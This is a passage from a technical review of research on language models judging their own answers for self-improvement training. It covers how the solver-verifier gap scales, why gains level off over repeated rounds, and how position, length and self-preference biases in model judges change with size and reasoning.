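The gap and the relative gap can move in opposite directions. Suppose filtering raises a weak model's accuracy from 40% to 55% on a set of equally hard questions. The gap is 15 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap, which is the share of errors removed, is 25%. If filtering raises a strong model's accuracy from 90% to 94%, the gap is only 4 points out of a possible 10, but the relative gap is 40%.

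The absolute gap is more directly useful for training because it shows roughly how much accuracy one round of learning from the filtered answers can add. The relative gap is better for comparing judges, but it gives a lot of weight to questions the model already gets right almost every time. Raising accuracy on a question from 98% to 100% gives a relative gap of 100%, the same as raising it from 20% to 100%.

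### How the gap changes with size

Song and colleagues measured both gaps in seven families of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Yi. They used base models, so that differences in later training would not distort the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer by several methods:

- In the multiple-choice method, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", with no written reasoning.
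- In the written method, the model gives a short justification and then a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- In the tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

The table shows the results for Qwen-2 on GSM8K when the judge kept answers it had scored 8 or higher.

| Model size | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
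| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

With this method, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training, and Song and colleagues conjectured that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. In the Qwen-1.5 family, however, the relative gap fell from 6.9% at 4 billion weights to 5.5% at 7 billion before rising again. The absolute gap showed no clear trend.

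The result also depended on how the model judged. With the multiple-choice method, filtering lowered the accuracy of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 models' answers by 5.6 and 2.0 points. The smallest models gained almost nothing from written judgments, and Song and colleagues concluded that small models cannot improve themselves. But their smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points with the multiple-choice method, so the minimum size for self-judging may also depend on the method.

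With the answering model held fixed, the gap grew as the judge got larger. With the judge held fixed, it shrank as the answering model got larger, because the errors became harder to detect. When a model judges its own answers, both sizes change together, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. For Qwen-2, the two effects roughly cancelled out above 1.5 billion weights, where the absolute gap stayed between 2 and 3 points.

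*Variation in Verification* (Zhou et al.) found the same decline when stronger models wrote the answers. It also found that, on maths problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. GPT-4o was also little better than a 7-billion-parameter judge at filtering strong models' answers. These results are discouraging for self-judged training, in which a strong model learns mostly from problems it still gets wrong.

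Some of the apparent advantage of large judges may come from consistency rather than accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested four open models and two frontier models as judges of competition proofs that people had already graded. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a frontier model can prove much more than a smaller model but check only slightly better, the gap between checking and proving ability should narrow as models grow, at least on proofs of this difficulty.

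### Models that check while they answer

The models in *Mind the Gap* date from 2023 and 2024, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length. Lu and colleagues included newer reasoning models in their comparison of 37 models on nine tasks. They measured the accuracy of the answers a judge accepted minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the absolute gap for a judge that only accepts or rejects. This gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when a model from another family judged them. More accurate models gained no more from judging their own answers than less accurate ones did.

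Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, raised answering accuracy by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families, the gain from self-judging fell after post-training, and the models accepted more of their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues noted that this seems to contradict the earlier finding that the gap grows with scale. They measured the absolute gap, whereas Song and colleagues had found growth only in the relative gap, which accounts for part of the conflict. Lu and colleagues' own explanation is that newer models check their work while answering, so a separate judgment mostly repeats a check the answer has already passed.

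On this account, the gap can be small because the model checks well and has already used that ability. Song and colleagues' results for chat models are consistent with this. The relative gap did not grow steadily with size in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct, though it did in Llama-2-Chat, which had only three models. None of these experiments isolates the cause, because post-training changes much besides the habit of checking.

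### Facts and sudoku

The gap also depends on the task. Song and colleagues expected a small gap on factual questions, because recognising the right answer seems to require the same knowledge as recalling it. They tested this on 3,610 trivia-like questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Accuracy in the Qwen-2 family rose from 6.5% in the smallest model to 41.5% in the largest, but the gap stayed below one point in every model they tested. They reported results only for multiple-choice judging, which had been the less stable method in mathematics, so written judgments might have done better. Lu and colleagues likewise found smaller gains on tests of knowledge than on mathematics and logic.

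*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could produce it, but with enough exposure their ability to produce it usually caught up. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the gap reopened because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

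The same pattern appeared in frontier models. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of professional basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The gap between answering and checking closed for earlier years on share prices, which the web covers more thoroughly, than it did on basketball scores. It never fully closed on lottery numbers. Smaller versions of these models had wider gaps, and more reasoning did not close them. For facts, the gap seems to depend mainly on how often a fact appeared in training, and a larger model may narrow it by memorizing more of them.

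These results are less encouraging for self-judging than they look, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be checked and did not test self-improvement. If GPT 5.4 checked its own basketball scores with the same error rates, filtering would raise their accuracy from 50% to 87%. But a model already rates its own wrong answers as likely, so it would probably accept more of them. It also can't select a right answer unless it sometimes produces one.

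After a fact was replaced with a new version, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it as correct, alongside the new one. A judge with this weakness could reward outdated answers.

Sudoku ought to suit self-judging much better, because checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, whereas solving sudoku is hard in general. Song and colleagues tested this with 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% and Llama-3.1 70B's from 1.7% to 7.2%. Most smaller models gained nothing, and filtering lowered the accuracy of Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B.

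An easy check helps only a model that can carry it out reliably. Song and colleagues suggested that models see many examples of people checking mathematics during pre-training but few of people checking sudoku. They acknowledged that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Still, sudoku is the clearest case in their study of a large gap that appears only in large models.

### Why repeated rounds run out

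Even a large gap stops being useful if training closes it. Song and colleagues trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, over repeated rounds on GSM8K. In each round, a model judged its own answers and then trained on those it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for every size. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, this took four rounds. With multiple-choice judging, it took one. If open-ended tasks behave similarly, the three rounds that Yuan and colleagues ran may have covered most of the period in which the gap was useful.

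The answers also became less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k answers is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The models became more likely to be right on the first attempt but less likely to find a rare correct answer in many attempts.

To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-weight model with two other filters. Variety did not fall when they filtered with an answer key, but it fell as before when they used a fixed 72-billion-weight model. A stronger judge was therefore not enough to prevent the loss. It accepted wrong answers on some questions, and training concentrated the model on those answers.

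Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, proposed equations for this levelling-off. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability the model gives to an answer, so lower values mean more confidence. Let Uₛ be the uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers and Uᵥ that of the answers it selects as a judge. Both fall during training:

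dUₛ/dt = −αE and dUᵥ/dt = −βE.

Here E is a driving force that grows with the gap, Uₛ − Uᵥ, and α and β set how quickly answering and checking improve. The theory assumes that checking starts ahead but answering improves faster (α > β). The gap then shrinks exponentially, and Uₛ and Uᵥ level off.

In the simplest case, E is proportional to the gap. Suppose Uₛ starts at 10, Uᵥ starts at 8, and α is twice β. Answering improves by 4 while checking improves by 2, so both stop at 6. If Uᵥ starts at 7 instead, both stop at 4. A larger initial gap allows more improvement, but the improvement still ends when the gap closes.

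Sun and colleagues' result depends on their assumption about α and β, which is that checking improves more slowly than answering. If checking improved as fast, the gap between the two would never close and the model could keep improving, as the most hopeful view of self-judging requires. Their theory therefore describes the levelling-off without explaining why answering catches up.

Their equations closely fitted ten rounds of training on small Phi and Llama models, with R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit, but many processes that slow down would produce a similar curve. Uncertainty is also different from error, although accuracy did improve in these runs. Phi-4-mini's, for example, rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on its MATH training questions. In a separate comparison of models with a billion weights, the one already post-trained improved most slowly, as expected if most of its gap had already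 closed.

An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, helps test whether checking keeps pace with answering. They trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve maths problems or to judge their own solutions, using an answer key in both cases. They then measured how well the models judged another model's solutions and how well they answered problems from six maths benchmarks.

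| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging accuracy after training to answer | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging accuracy after training to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Answering accuracy after training to answer | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Answering accuracy after training to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

Chen and colleagues concluded that learning to answer does not bring a matching improvement in judging. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judging improved almost as much from learning to answer as from learning to judge. Three sizes are too few to show whether that is a trend. The effect of learning to judge on answering was more consistent. At every size, models trained only to judge answered about as well as those trained to answer. This supports training judging as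 a separate skill, at least where an answer key can supply the labels.

### How close self-judging comes to an answer key

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared self-judged training with training on correct labels at three model sizes. Each person in their puzzles either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who is who. They trained Gemma 3 models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. In one version of the self-judged training, the model judged finished answers, and in another it also revised those it rejected.

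| Accuracy | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Self-judged, best of four settings | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Self-judged with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Trained with the answer key | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The largest model came closest to the result with the answer key, but it also started closest, so a fairer comparison is the share of the answer key's gain that self-judging achieved. Without revision, that share was 13% for the smallest model, 62% for the middle one and 59% for the largest. With revision, it was 0%, 72% and 87%. Greater size therefore clearly helped between 1 and 4 billion weights, but beyond that it helped only when the model could also revise its answers. The last comparison is uncertain, because the answer key improved the largest model by only 6.1 points.

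More rounds of self-judging did not make up for the lack of an answer key. For the middle model, a second self-judged round raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.3%, and a third raised it to 44.1%. When Qi and colleagues used the answer key in the second round instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. The self-judged model also solved about as many puzzles in 32 attempts as it had before training, which suggests that training mostly made it more likely to give answers it could already find.

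The gains were smaller when the training covered broader mathematics, including proofs and other questions without checkable answers. The 4-billion-weight model improved by 1.4 to 2.9 points on three maths benchmarks but not on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspected that the judge could not reliably separate correct reasoning from plausible mistakes on such questions. Without labels for the training questions, they could not rule out that the questions were too different from the tests.

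## Whether position and length bias shrink in larger models

When a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, its verdict often depends on their order in the prompt or their length. Larger judges change fewer verdicts when the order changes, at least on standard tests. But order still affects some of the strongest models when two answers are nearly equal in quality, and training may consist largely of such pairs.

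### How researchers measure the two biases

A judge's flip rate is the share of answer pairs on which its verdict changes when the answers are shown in the opposite order. Its lean is how far the first-shown answer's share of wins is from 50%. A judge that flips towards the first answer as often as towards the second can have a high flip rate but no lean. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first-shown answer won on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini judged, and on 17 when the newer GPT-4.1-mini did. The newer judge had a smaller lean, but order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions for both.

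To test for length bias, researchers use padded answers, as Soumik did, or answers of equal quality but different length. They also correlate verdicts with length differences across ordinary pairs of answers. This is easy to do, but it doesn't separate bias from merit, because longer answers are often more complete.

Zheng and colleagues measured both biases in 2023. To test position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. To test length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version 21 times, and GPT-4 did so twice. The models are now old, but the position test resembles self-judged training more closely than most later ones,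 because both answers came from the same model.

### Flip rates by model size

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, turning off or minimizing built-in reasoning where possible. MT-Bench has open-ended questions, and JudgeBench has harder pairs labelled for objective correctness. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Lean, MT-Bench |
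|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 19.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 5.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 12.3% | 16.4% | 4.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 4.1% | 8.5% | 1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (large) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 19.6% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 8.3 points |

Flip rate and lean both fall from Haiku to Opus. GPT-5.4 flips less often than its smaller version but leans much more. Across OpenAI's main models, the lean grew from 4.5 points in GPT-4o to 5.3 in GPT-4.1 and 8.3 in GPT-5.4. By lean alone, OpenAI's judges would seem to be getting worse.

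Older open models also improved from 8B to 70B parameters, but not from 70B to 405B. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave consistent verdicts on 69% of MT-Bench pairs and 47% of pairs about software development. Llama-3.3-70B reached 80% and 89%, and Llama-3.1-405B reached 77% and 79%. The 70B model is a later release, so its lead over the 405B model may come from better training. The 8B model also failed to return a usable verdict about a quarter of the time on MT-Bench.

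A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only slight position bias on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on one.

### Less easily swayed, or fewer close calls

A lower flip rate in a larger judge may mean that order sways it less, or that it finds a clear difference in more pairs, which leaves fewer close pairs for order to decide.

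The second explanation matters because how close two answers seem depends partly on the judge. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave models a right and a wrong answer to choose between. With a passage containing the evidence, Gemini 1.5 was right 93% of the time when the correct answer came first and 91% when it came second. Without the passage, the model was less able to tell the same answers apart, and the figures fell to 77% and 61%.

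The JudgeBench results may have the same cause. Opus 4.6 matched the correct label on about 96% of those pairs and Llama 3.3 70B on 66%, which means that far fewer of the pairs can have been close calls for Opus. Norman and colleagues did not control for this difference.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) controlled for the human-rated quality gap between the texts in each pair. They used school texts that teachers had rated for readability and student essays with human scores, then compared two model sizes from each of three families on the quarter of pairs closest in rating and the quarter farthest apart. The flip rates below are calculated from their consistency figures.

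| Smaller → larger judge | School texts, closest | School texts, farthest | Essays, closest | Essays, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano → mini | 28% → 34% | 10% → 4% | 26% → 38% | 15% → 16% |
| Ministral 3, 3B → 14B | 30% → 27% | 8% → 3% | 35% → 23% | 6% → 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 12B | 91% → 43% | 54% → 4% | 81% → 22% | 47% → 5% |

Gemma improved a lot with size and Ministral a little, but the larger GPT-5.4 model flipped more often than the smaller one on close pairs in both collections. It did better only on the school texts that were easy to separate.

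Shi and colleagues also found more flips when answers were close in quality, but they estimated the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts and counted flips as ties. Flips therefore make the estimated gap smaller, which accounts for part of the result. For example, a judge that flips on half its pairs can give a model a win rate of at most 75%.

The cleanest control uses pairs with no quality gap. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and allowed ties. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders on 58 pairs, Qwen2.5-14B on 32 and Qwen2.5-32B on 5. The 32B judge called 34 pairs a tie in both orders. This supports the first explanation, since there was no real quality difference for the larger judge to detect. Usami and colleagues warn that the three judges are particular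 set-ups, not samples of their model families.

The improvement does not extend reliably to the strongest models. Lech Mazur (2026) had judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model flipped on 45% of the pairs where it gave decisive verdicts. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, flipped most often, at 66%, although it had flipped on only about 11% of MT-Bench pairs in the other study.

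### The pairs that training uses

Position bias affects only training loops where the judge compares answers. The original self-rewarding method scored each answer separately, while SERL and Kimi K2 used comparisons.

In such a loop, a better judge can still flip more often. Suppose a small judge flips on 60% of close pairs and 5% of the rest, and a tenth of the pairs are close. Its overall flip rate is about 11%. Now suppose a larger judge flips on 40% of close pairs and 3% of the rest, but the policy's answers have become so alike that four-fifths of the pairs are close. The larger judge's overall flip rate is about 33%, even though it flips less often on both kinds of pair.

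*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal representations of preferred and rejected answers moved closer together over successive rounds, which shrinks the DPO update. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) deliberately narrowed the gap between preferred and rejected answers by raising the target score for the rejected answer from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, on the reasoning that the policy stops learning from easy pairs.

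Some indirect evidence points the other way. When Zhou and colleagues ran the original method on Mistral-7B, 5,000 questions yielded 3,696 usable pairs in the first round, 3,588 in the second and 3,646 in the third. If the answers had become indistinguishable to the judge, more of them should have received equal scores, leaving fewer usable pairs. But a judge can give different scores to answers of equal quality, as Usami's equal pairs show.

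None of these studies tracked a judge's flip rate on the current policy's answers from round to round. The nearest evidence is from Meta-Rewarding, where the model's preference for the judgment shown first grew during training, most when the two judgments gave the same score.

The direction of position bias may also change. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that models favour the first option when all the options are good and later ones when quality is lower. A correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the answer in one position, estimated on an early policy's answers, could therefore increase the bias once the answers improve.

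### Whether larger judges discount padding

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges became less reliable as answers grew longer without getting better. *OffsetBias* (2024) found that length began to affect judgments once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

Norman and colleagues report that length bias has mostly gone. Among their 21 judges, GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation between the length difference and the verdict, at 0.010, compared with 0.003 for GPT-4o. With 2,391 comparisons the sampling error is about 0.02, so there is no clear trend with size. The correlations are also surprisingly low, since even an unbiased judge should favour longer answers somewhat if those answers tend to be more complete.

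Tests with deliberate padding gave different results. Soumik found that Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama judges preferred padded answers, with length biases of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o had a bias of −0.04, and Claude preferred the shorter version, with a bias of −0.12. All the judges could recognise missing content, choosing the complete answer over a truncated one with 88% to 100% accuracy. The preference for padding varied by model family, and both Gemini models showed it.

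*AudioJudge* (2025) found that every judge also preferred the longer of two spoken answers with tied ratings. This bias hardly changed the ranking of the models under test, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data. It could have a larger effect in a training loop whose answers have become alike, because ties would be more common.

A small bias does more damage when the answers differ less in other ways. If quality differences contribute five times as much as length to the spread of a judge's scores, and quality and length are independent, the scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length. If the quality differences shrink until they contribute only as much as length, the correlation rises to 0.7, even though the judge's bias toward longer answers hasn't changed.

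Length bias also builds up over repeated rounds of training, because it pushes the same way on every question and each round starts from the longer answers that the last one produced. If two answers typically differ by 500 characters, a correlation of 0.01 between length and verdict means the preferred answer is on average 5 characters longer than the rejected one, while a correlation of 0.3 means it is 150 characters longer. In the first self-rewarding run, answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. None of these studies compares how quickly answers lengthen under small and large judges.

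### What written reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering often reduces the effect of order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to D and measured the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy.

| Model | Answering directly | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
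| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion weights) | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Li and colleagues concluded that scale reduces position bias, but within the Qwen3 family this holds only when the models reason before answering. When they answer directly, position bias is larger at 235 billion parameters than at 8 billion. The measure also makes accurate models look less biased, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little accuracy to lose in any position.

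Choosing a correct option is also easier than choosing between two decent essays, and the evidence is less favourable for judging. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges' scores for the same pair in both orders, and found that judging without written reasoning reduced the largest discrepancies. A judge that first argues for one answer may become more certain of a choice that was influenced by the order. Mazur's result for GPT-5.4 is at least consistent with this.

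For length, the question is more open. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning and noted that allowing it could change all their bias figures.

### What the corrections leave behind

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. This helps the most biased judges most. In *LCES* (2025), a similar correction raised agreement with human scores on one collection of essays from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.628 to 0.633 for Llama-3.1-8B, which was more consistent.

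But swapping the order only removes bad verdicts; it doesn't correct them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared the relevance of text passages, and between 24% and 45% of pairs ended as ties. The share rose as the passages became closer in relevance. The worse passage rarely won outright. A policy trained on the remaining verdicts would avoid learning from many wrong ones, but it would also learn less from each round.

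A judge's preference can also be misleading when it stays the same after the two answers are swapped. On Usami's equal pairs, Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders 27 times out of 60. A filter based on swapping would keep all 27 as real preferences for training, though the two answers in each pair met identical requirements. Swapping doesn't remove length bias either, because a judge that favors longer answers can pick the longer one in both orders.

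A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from choosing between equal answers, but it also reduced the judge's success at detecting the smallest real difference from 94% to 50%. Prompting strategies in general have had modest success. Of the 20 combinations of judge and strategy that Soumik tried on MT-Bench, only two gave gains that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Developers can also train judges to avoid position bias. *J1* (2025) trained Llama judges with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using one reward for correct verdicts and another for choosing the same answer in both orders. The first reward needs pairs whose better answer is already known, so this correction depends on an outside check.

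Length-controlled win rates work for comparing finished models, but they correct an average, not the individual verdicts used to form training pairs. Training loops such as those in Meta-Rewarding and SERL therefore use cruder rules that favour shorter answers. These rules can penalise an answer that is longer because it is more complete. They would also add to the bias of a judge already biased towards short answers, as Soumik's Claude judge was.

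## Whether larger models favour their own answers less

Self-preference is harder to measure than position or length bias. Researchers can test for those biases by swapping the answers or padding one, without changing the quality. But stronger models write better answers, so a strong judge should often choose its own answer even if it is fair.

### Judges that recognise their own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and asked it to pick the better summary in one test and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time without training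 for the task, and the two weaker models did worse.

All three models tended to favour their own summaries. When two of them judged the same pairs, the rates at which they chose their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they cannot both have been judging on merit.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. The researchers also tested false author labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came to prefer whichever summary was labelled as theirs. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or to Llama 2.

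If recognition causes self-preference, and stronger models are better at recognising their own work, the bias should grow as models improve. But Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that a correlation between the two does not prove that one causes the other. They also had no independent measure of which summary was better, so they could not tell how much of the preference was justified.

### How much of the preference is deserved

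Chen and colleagues dealt with that problem by using questions with answer keys. The questions came from MATH500 (maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice tests of knowledge) and MBPP+ (short Python tasks). Their 11 judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and had between 3 and 72 billion weights. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Each judge received every pair in both orders, could call a tie, and gave its verdict without written reasoning.

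Across the 11 models, the correlation between accuracy in answering and accuracy in judging was 0.80 in maths, 0.71 on knowledge and 0.90 in code. Stronger models also chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When only one of the two models being compared had answered correctly and Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time in maths and 81% to 89% of the time on knowledge and code.

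These figures flatter strong judges, because every pair includes the judge's own answer. A model that is usually right can therefore score well by always voting for itself. The full results show how much the opponent matters:

| Judge accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, against Llama-3.2-1B | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Knowledge, against Llama-3.2-1B | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Code, against Llama-3.2-1B | 86.9% | 93.9% |
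| Maths, against GPT-4o | 60.6% | 76.4% |
| Knowledge, against GPT-4o | 74.8% | 60.4% |
| Code, against GPT-4o | 64.3% | 42.1% |

The larger judge was more accurate than the smaller one on all three tests when the opponent was weak, but only in maths when the opponent was GPT-4o. The smaller judge preferred GPT-4o's answer to its own more often, which was often the correct choice. When its own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, the 7B judge chose its own 27% of the time and the 72B judge 58%. In self-judged training, the competing answers come from a model exactly as strong as the judge, so accuracy against a much weaker opponent is a poor guide to the judge's accuracy there.

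Chen and colleagues also found that harmful self-preference tended to increase with capability. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong in maths and its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time, compared with 57% for the 3B model. Between those two sizes, the rate also rose from 54% to 73% on knowledge and from 47% to 63% in code. The trend in code was less consistent across model families, as the rate fell from 65% for Llama-3.1-8B to 44% for Llama-3.3-70B.

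The 86% is an average over opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, but only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak models rarely solve a maths problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so several of the 100% figures probably come from very few questions.

### Self-preference or poor judgment

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed another explanation. The questions a model gets wrong are usually difficult for it, so it may also misjudge other models' answers to them. It might choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right, rather than because it favours itself.

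They tested this by changing the author of the wrong answer:

1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with an opponent's right one, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. The researchers replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares that with the same right answer.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first. What remains is the excess that comes from judging its own answer.

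For example, if a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, the excess is 10 percentage points. The other 50 points reflect poor judgment.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. It removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. But the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so some may have been better than the summaries they replaced.

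Results also varied widely between judges. The correction removed more than 100% of self-preference where a judge ended up with a negative excess, and in the average these cases offset others in which a large bias remained. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correction removed only 60% to 69% on the three tests with answer keys.

### How the excess changes with size

The Qwen2.5 series shows how much the correction matters. Each judge below compared its own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts. Three other models decided by majority vote which answer was better. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

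| Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge performed at about chance, whether it or another model had written the answer. Larger judges were much better at rejecting worse answers, but they improved more on other models' answers than on their own. The 32B judge, the largest, wrongly voted for its own answers least often, but it also had the largest bias towards itself. It was more than twice as likely to vote for a worse answer if it had written that answer.

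The excess also tended to rise with size on the tests with answer keys:

| Smaller → larger judge | Maths | Knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B → 72B | −1.5 → 20.0 points | 2.8 → 19.3 points | −0.4 → 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | −4.7 → −2.1 points | 0.3 → 7.3 points | 1.0 → 6.5 points |
| Gemma 2, 9B → 27B | −1.6 → 1.4 points | −5.9 → 0.9 points | 0.0 → 8.4 points |

All nine comparisons point in the same direction, but several of the figures are too close to zero to be significant. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers to test.

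The trend might arise partly because a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing than the ones that replace them, which would lead any judge to vote for them more often. When Roytburg and colleagues used replacements only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, the average excess across the three tests fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. Both lower figures have a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the remaining evidence of bias is moderate for the 72B judge and weak for the 32B one.

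In another check, they kept only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The excess was still 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. It should have disappeared if the judges chose their own answers only because they believed the conclusions. These judges therefore seem to respond to their own way of reasoning or writing as well as to the conclusions they reach.

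### Whether reasoning first reduces the bias

Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned before giving a verdict. The table shows how often two of the Qwen judges chose their own wrong answer over a right one. The judges in the last column are models of the same sizes that learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
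|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Maths, 32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Knowledge, 7B | 64% | 40% | 33% |
| Knowledge, 32B | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Code, 7B | 48% | 33% | 16% |
| Code, 32B | 50% | 30% | 5% |

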